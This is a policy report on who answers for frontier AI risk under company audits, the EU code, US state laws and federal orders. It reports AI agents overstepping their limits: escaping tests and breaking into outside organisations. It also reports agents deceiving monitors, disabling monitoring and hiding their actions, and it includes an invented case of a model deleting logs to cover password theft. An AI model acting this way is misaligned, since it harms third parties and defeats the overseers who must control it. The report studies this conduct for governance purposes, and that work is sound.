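Combining all three gives the best protection and costs the most. For a company starting from nothing, governance looks like the best place to begin. In the invented release, a model audit would have caught the filter's failure in Korean only if it had taken place in the few weeks between the tests and the launch. A governance audit at any time in the previous year could have found that nobody was responsible for challenging test results, a fault that would have affected every later model too.

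Developers release major models about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A company on that schedule would release about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend different audit frequencies for different subjects, from yearly reviews to continuous auditing. A yearly review may be enough for the board's powers but is too slow for a filter.

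### Secrets and scarce skills

To find out whether a safeguard works, auditors may need incident records, test results, code and access to the systems that run the models, in addition to policies and organisation charts. Each extra person with that access raises the risk of a leak, and a stolen model could be dangerous in itself.

Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to limit the danger. A company can give auditors different levels of access, let them study secret material only in a controlled "clean room", or limit how long they have access and how much they can see at once. These measures also slow the work, and a company could use them to keep an auditor away from something embarrassing, so it would make sense for the board, rather than the managers under audit, to settle disputes over access.

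Audits of models are also limited by a shortage of AI safety specialists, whom developers want to hire to build and test models. A company could move its own testers into the audit team, but they should not audit work they recently did, which in a small field may exclude them from most of the interesting audits. Audits of a company's systems and governance rely much more on skills that security and financial auditors already have.

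Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee run the audit function and bring in outside specialists. The employee can see the most sensitive material, while the outsiders supply missing skills and depend less on the company for their careers. This seems sensible, but the audit function can be no more independent than the board it reports to. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both sit on their companies' boards, so an auditor there would do better to report to a committee without executives.

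### Inside audit and outside review

Companies have been somewhat more willing to promise outside review than internal audit. G42 scored 90% for committing to an annual outside audit, and Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual review of only whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI scored 50% for outside tests of its security and safeguards. Gomez and colleagues found that most outside reviews were similarly narrow. Specialist firms test a particular model or certify a company's security, but there is little evidence that anyone checks the organisation as a whole.

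An outside reviewer has two advantages over an internal auditor. It does not depend on one company for all its income if it has other clients, and it may be able to tell the public what it finds. An internal auditor normally reports privately to the board, so if the directors do nothing, regulators and customers may never find out.

Outside evaluators' freedom to publish is less secure than it looks, though. None of the twelve frameworks promised to let them report their findings without interference, and all twelve scored 0% on this in SaferAI's study. Anthropic has since promised reviewers of its Risk Reports considerable freedom to comment in public. The more usual difficulty is that the company sets the terms, as OpenAI did for METR's visit.

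An internal auditor is at the company all year, and so could study how staff use a model before release, which outside reviews mostly miss, and check months later whether managers had fixed a fault. Outsiders who arrive for a week have to rely on employees to tell them where to look. They would learn more if they could start from the internal auditor's reports, and the auditor would have less reason to be lenient with management if outsiders were going to read those reports.

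## The European Union: a duty to allocate responsibility, and who enforces it

SaferAI could mark a company down for having no risk officer or internal auditor, but it could not make the company appoint one. The European Union (EU) comes closer to requiring one. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and a code of practice describes how they can meet those duties. Commitment 8 of the code deals entirely with who is responsible for what.

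The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned the duties for such models into ten commitments on safety and security. Its writers, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, which would give the regulator many more models to oversee.

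### Four roles and five levels

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles, which closely resemble the board and the three lines of the three lines model.

Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. It should go to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council.

Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It should go to senior executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They delegate parts of it to the managers of particular research areas or products. The executives control the budget and the schedule, which gives them the kind of authority that ISO's definition requires of a risk owner, although they also have the most to gain from a release.

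To balance this, at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, should help the owners, monitor what they do and carry out risk assessments. This executive must not also be responsible for research or products.

Assurance means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role should do this, with support from an internal audit team "or equivalent" and, where appropriate, outside reviewers.

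Companies have to spread these roles across five levels: the board, senior management, operational teams, internal auditors and external auditors. The two auditor levels apply only "if available", so a company without internal auditors does not automatically break the commitment.

The more detailed instructions about who should hold each role are optional too. A company that follows all of them is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. One that departs from them can still argue that its own arrangement is clear and suits its structure. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler versions. For example, a single board member can oversee the risks instead of a committee.

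Under the rule about the monitoring executive, if one person at OpenAI runs both research and safety, as the July reports suggested, that person could own the risks but not also monitor them. The same would apply to Jared Kaplan if he is still both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Either company could still comply if another executive did the monitoring.

None of the four roles includes an explicit power to accept a risk. The code requires written criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but a company could fill all four roles and still leave it unclear who approves a release.

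### Resources and risk culture

Commitment 8 also requires boards to ensure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is unusual in a corporate governance rule, but including it is sensible because thorough tests of a frontier model use the same chips that researchers want for training the next one. A risk officer without a share of those chips has to rely on other people's results.

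The last part of the commitment is for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues give examples of such a culture rather than fixed requirements: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys show that people feel comfortable raising concerns.

Another example is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives "competent authorities" information about systemic risks, if that person reasonably believes the information is true. It is unclear whether this would have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, because METR is a nonprofit, not an authority. The example about challenging decisions might be more relevant to him, but it is too general to settle a dispute about what an employee may tell outsiders.

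### What a signature changes

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8.

A signatory that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate for this purpose. But following it is not "conclusive evidence", so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

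The main practical benefit of signing the code is knowing what the regulator will look at. The European Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and warns other companies to expect "a larger number of requests for information and requests for access", according to the law firm Skadden (2025). The Commission can also consider whether a company has kept to the code when it sets a fine.

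A company that has not signed the code must still report to the European Commission how it intends to comply, through the same system that signatories use to submit their documents. The Act requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, but does not prescribe Commitment 8's four roles. The company could propose a different division of responsibility, but would have to persuade the Commission that it works.

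Signatories must also give the regulator an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of approving it, including a description of how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. They only have to publish a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. xAI's public framework doesn't identify a risk owner, but under the code the regulator should already have a description of how xAI allocates responsibility.

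### OpenAI's public framework and the four roles

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one of these public summaries. Set against Commitment 8, it looks like this:

| Role | What OpenAI has published | Who holds the role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes | The board of a legal entity |
| Ownership | OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the code, and unnamed teams respond to incidents | A legal entity only |
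| Support and monitoring | Legal and compliance reviews check that staff follow the framework | Nobody specified |
| Assurance | OpenAI assesses the framework once a year, and outside audits cover information security | Nobody specified |

None of the four roles is assigned to a named post. Some of the executives who may propose changes to the document, such as the chief compliance officer, would be natural candidates. Appendix B of the older Preparedness Framework specifies who accepts a risk, but not who manages it from day to day or who checks the manager's work.

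Oversight is the most complete of the four, although the Irish board's powers are unclear. The people who build and test the models work mainly for other parts of OpenAI, and the framework does not specify whether the Irish directors could stop a release the chief executive had approved.

The full version that OpenAI must give the regulator may fill these gaps, so they do not prove that it has broken the code. OpenAI has also named a head of safety, Saachi Jain, who could be the monitoring executive if she has no responsibility for research or products. But the public version could easily be clearer, since adding four job titles would not help an attacker. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has a chapter on responsibility with separate parts on roles, resources and risk culture. OpenAI's section on responsibility is four short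 paragraphs and leaves out resources and culture.

### Who answers for frontier risk in Brussels

The AI Office, part of the Commission's technology department, DG CONNECT, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The commissioner who speaks for it is Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, and members of the European Parliament can question her about its work. Parliament can vote out the whole Commission but not a single commissioner, and it is unlikely to take so drastic a step over poor supervision of AI.

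One member, Piotr Müller of Poland, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of them had technical backgrounds. Shortly before the office gained its full powers, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

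In July 2025, the experts who had led the work on the safety chapter wanted the safety unit to have 100 people, well above either number. They praised the staff but thought the Commission needed higher pay and faster hiring to compete for talent. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it had no regulation to enforce. They also complained that constant deadlines made it "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", which could mean that the Commission learns about a new danger from the company that created it.

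In June, the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But it appointed the experts only two months before that year ended. On October 9, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

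The AI Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, but enforcement starts only in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules began, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The office can demand information and access to a model, run its own evaluations and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or up to €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

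These powers are much stronger than those of the American lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. But they have a weakness, which the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit described to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A company can announce that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit would rather know what regulators can do to prevent the next incident, and suggested that they might restrict a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem.

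Member states remain responsible for national security and for most AI systems built on models, such as software that sorts job applications. Their authorities also receive some reports of serious incidents. If someone used a model to shut down a hospital's computers in Lyon, the AI Office could question the developer, but French agencies would have to deal with the attack. No official in Brussels has the responsibility for the whole risk that an executive at an AI company should have under Commitment 8.

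### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke to Euractiv, which reported the demand in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers secure their models, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also asked how developers let outsiders evaluate their models and how they monitor use after release. None of the questions Virkkunen has described publicly concerns who inside a company approved a dangerous test. The AI Office could ask about this, because signatories agree to keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and to provide that information on request.

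In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The AI Office's response is a small example of a forum rejecting an actor's first explanation, which Bovens considered essential to accountability.

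Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a more cautious spokesperson, who told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

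Google disclosed a similar incident on September 18. During a cybersecurity test, one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. The reported investigations concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be because their incidents came to light first, but if the Commission never looks into Google's case, it will have to explain why it treated Google differently.

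OpenAI may also have failed to file a required incident report, which would be far easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment. In May its models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report on this incident, although the AI Act required one. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved.

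### Whether the Act covers a test

The dispute over the break-ins concerns both how serious they were and whether the AI Act applies to them. Both companies were testing their models at the time. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. It is not obvious how such a law applies to a model that no customer can use yet, and Gori sees no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over such models.

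The Commission takes a broader view, saying a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes Brussels has the legal powers it needs, though he wants the AI Office to have more political support, money and expertise.

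The Commission's argument is strongest for models that later go on sale. A company cannot assess risk properly if it starts on the day of release, so the duty has to apply in some form during development. The argument is much weaker for a model the company never sells. OpenAI ran its July test on several models, and if one of them was already on the market in Europe, the exclusion would be hard to apply to that model.

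Either side could cite the clause on real-world conditions. The agents attacked real companies, so the conditions were not simulated. But nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have planned to test the agents on real companies, and a lawyer could argue that an escape is an accident rather than a form of testing.

The code helps the Commission too. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks during development, including before a model reaches the market, and agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. However, the code is a way of complying with the Act, and a court might decide that it cannot create duties the Act leaves out. OpenAI could also point out that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

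If the companies win this argument, the AI Office could question them about the models they sell but not about the tests in which the break-ins happened. The victims would have to rely on other laws. Gori mentions the EU's Product Liability Directive, which gives manufacturers a possible defence if a product escaped their control without their consent. He thinks it matters whether an AI developer can use this defence just by claiming this happened, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

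## California, New York and Illinois: published frameworks, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk to include risk from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which covers models that only the company's own staff use. The EU's AI Act is less clear on this point, and European lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that no customer can use yet.

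The three laws share most of their wording, which first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control.

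### California: a company must keep its own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The state does not require a risk committee, a risk officer or an internal auditor, so a company can probably satisfy this by briefly describing whatever it already does. Commitment 8 of the EU's code is far more specific about who should do what.

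The company must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It does not have to identify the person who makes that decision.

SB 53's main strength is that a company can now be liable for breaking its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and can also sue over missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Before the law, the main consequence for a company that ignored its safety policy was criticism. But a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, and critics have already made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance.

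A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury
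- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts under the first item only if someone is hurt. Amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' attempts to hide their actions fell under the fourth item. If OpenAI had reported it, the public would not necessarily know, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

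### From an employee to the directors

SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel for when they believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

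This is the closest SB 53 comes to making a board answerable, since directors who have received a warning cannot later claim they weren't told. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring could have reached the directors this way. But a quarter is a long time when a company releases a new model every few months.

The law forbids retaliation against a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee can take a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If the employee shows that raising the concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order temporary protection during the case.

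This part of SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so it may not help Tomek Korbak. It does not protect contractors either, because lawmakers removed them from the bill.

### New York: registration and a shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

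New York's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's rules on frameworks. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

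Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has. This is a good rule because a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's office can write further rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident, so the requirements could become stricter without a new law. But the act has no whistleblower section of its own, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. This argument is a legal version of the problem of many hands, though courts would probably hear it even without the provision.

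### Illinois: an auditor from outside

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Registration and whistleblower protection start on January 1, 2027, and the rules on frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

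The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, and explains any material departures. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. This is close to checking whether the company has risk owners in ISO's sense. An auditor who found that the executive in charge of biological risks could not delay a release could report it in this assessment.

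Like the audits G42 promised, this audit checks compliance, so a company with a weak test for biological weapons could pass by running the test as promised.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, but the act gives neither a general right to demand the full version. This is a poor arrangement, because state officials could be trusted with some details that would be dangerous to publish.

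### Contacts, but no risk owners

None of the three laws requires a company to name the individual who owns or accepts a risk. New York and Illinois require named contacts, but these people only have to receive questions from the government, so a company could choose lawyers with no say over releases. The only person who must certify the results of a safety review is the lead auditor in Illinois, who works for another firm.

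The laws do not make officers personally liable either, and their fines for safety violations fall on the developer. Individuals may still be liable under other laws. Florida's attorney general, for example, sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI over alleged deception about ChatGPT's risks (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

The states have divided the work of receiving reports and enforcing the rules as follows:

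| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue over an unreported incident | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
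| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the official who can sue, while in California and New York they go to another agency, which can pass them on. These agencies must review the reports and publish anonymized yearly summaries, but the laws do not make any official responsible for reducing the risk. They also do not give the agencies the power to order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, which the EU's AI Office has.

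### One invented incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, engineers at a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue find gaps in an activity log. A model they use to write software has deleted two days of entries to hide that it was collecting passwords for a power company's control systems. This did not happen during a test, and nobody has used the passwords. The engineers conclude that the model deceived them to avoid monitoring and that an attack on the grid could have been catastrophic.

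The company must report the incident to New York's office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9. Illinois has the same deadline but requires the company to notify both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company has until March 21 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the passwords posed an imminent danger to life, each of the three laws would require the company to alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday morning.

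Now suppose the company reports nothing until May. For a first violation, each state can seek at most $1 million, so the three together can seek $3 million, about 80 minutes of the company's revenue. If the company also broke its own framework by letting the model edit the log, each attorney general could add a second violation. If the courts treated this as a "subsequent" violation, the total could reach $10 million, which is 0.05% of the company's yearly revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

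A $3 million fine is about 0.6% of revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just over $500 million. That amount alone is unlikely to change a decision about a release date, though a fine might still embarrass a company, and directors may care about that more than the money. California's bill originally set a maximum fine of $10 million, which lawmakers cut to $1 million.

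If the company reports on time and has followed its framework, it owes nothing under the three acts, even if someone later uses the stolen passwords to black out a city. The city's residents would have to use another law to hold the company liable.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He had opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI had no such power. Other states had also questioned OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows.

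*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta says this endangers the public and critical infrastructure and makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as safety. The second is that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety and security.

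Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, try to deceive monitors and attack third parties. He also cites OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence, including its report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He wrote in his newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", as quoted in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026).

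Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous. Either order could matter far more than a $1 million fine. The court could, for example, require OpenAI to monitor tests better and penalize it if it disobeyed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general on standards for the whole industry.

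Pusateri has a point about competitors, since Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents. But a common problem can still be foreseeable, and the court will presumably care more about what OpenAI knew and did. The nuisance claim may be harder for Bonta to prove, because the known victims are particular organisations and he has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's tests endangered the public as a whole.

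California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". He can also press for changes through his continuing role in overseeing OpenAI, under a memorandum the company signed with him in 2025.

### Reporting an incident and being liable for it

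Whether a company has met a reporting duty depends on whether it told the right office in time, not on how much harm the incident caused. This makes the duty fairly easy to enforce, because an attorney general only has to prove that an incident qualified and that the report was late or missing. Reports can also alert officials to a danger in time to warn other companies.

Liability in court depends on whether the company's conduct was wrongful. The state or a victim usually has to prove what the company did, that the law forbids it and, in a claim for damages, that it caused the harm. This can take years, but both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The amount the company may have to pay can also rise with the damage. If a company expects only to report a disaster, it has a reason to keep good records, but expecting to pay for the damage gives it a reason to prevent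 the disaster.

All three acts preserve duties under other laws, so filing a report does not protect a company from lawsuits under those laws. The New York and Illinois acts, however, bar private citizens from suing over breaches of the acts themselves.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead have protected some developers from liability for critical harms. As introduced in February, it covered developers that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company that was careless but not reckless could then have avoided paying its victims by publishing these documents, which would have removed much of the pressure to make its safeguards work.

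### The industry's objections

Technology companies and other businesses have strongly resisted broad state AI laws, and the federal government has discouraged them, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. Anthropic, however, supported SB 53.

A common objection is that companies will face different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's law as part of "an emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine seems right about frameworks, because a company can write one document that satisfies all three states. Reporting is more complicated. The invented incident involves four recipients and two deadlines, although a company could send everyone the same report within 72 hours. The patchwork would become a bigger problem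 if more states added conflicting requirements.

Supporters also argue that states had to act because Congress had not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed the bill. In 2025 California Attorney General Bonta opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, arguing that states can respond more flexibly to a fast-changing technology. Lawmakers rejected the ban that July.

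FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes audits as contentious among some industry groups. External audits, like internal ones, are complicated by the risk of leaks and a shortage of specialists. Illinois addresses leaks through rules on confidentiality and on-site review, and delaying audits until 2028 gives auditors some time to hire. At the signing, the Daily Herald reported, Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer with rules rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

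Each state's law also lets officials designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a company that meets the federal standard does not have to follow the state's version as well. In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

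## The US federal government: which agency answers for frontier AI risk

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law that could replace the state ones. Federal officials work from presidential orders, purchasing rules and older statutes, which *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026) describes as a patchwork. The main order on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It divides most of the work among three departments and several White House offices, but does not mention export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

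### What the June order set up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for such models. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. The aim is for companies running power grids or banks to use the model to fix their own weaknesses before attackers get it. A rejected May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

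The order also created a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The administration launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE.

Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The duties fall as follows:

| Body | Task | Legal authority | Reports to |
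| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse and helps design the test and framework | The June order | The President |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Helps design the test and framework; its director decides which models are covered | The June order | Secretary of War |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps design the test and framework; directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies | The June order and its power to issue binding directives to those agencies | Secretary of Homeland Security |
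| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Secretary of Commerce, through the standards agency NIST |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Runs export controls | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Secretary of Commerce |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on most of the order's tasks | The June order | The President |
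| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises on the test and on which models are covered | The June order | The President |

BIS is the only body in the table that has claimed the power to stop a developer from providing a model to its customers, but the order gives it no task. CISA can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies.

### Shared tasks and missing ones

Three departments design the hacking test together, but the order gives the decision about each model to one person, the NSA director. The director must consult CISA and two White House offices but does not have to consult Treasury.

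How the agencies divide testing is less clear. CAISI, where the OpenAI Foundation director Paul Christiano also works, already tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. The NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with it on evaluations. But the order doesn't mention CAISI, only its parent agency, NIST, as a body to consult. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places experts in government. The NSA has more experts in hacking and can handle classified information, while a civilian agency can explain its methods more openly. The NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so it has an interest in some software flaws staying unfixed.

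The choice of trusted partners has no clear owner either. The order leaves it to developers and "the Federal Government", without specifying an agency.

The test covers only hacking. If a developer found that its new model could help an amateur grow a virus, CAISI could test the model with the developer's agreement, and BIS might try to restrict it, but the order would not require any official to act. It also would not require any official to act if a model escaped its developer's control. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the framework also leaves out models whose code developers release to the public.

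Even for hacking, the order makes no one responsible for accepting the residual risk. The NSA director decides whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered, not whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The order also does not specify what happens if the government's tests go badly and the 30 days run out. Formally, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

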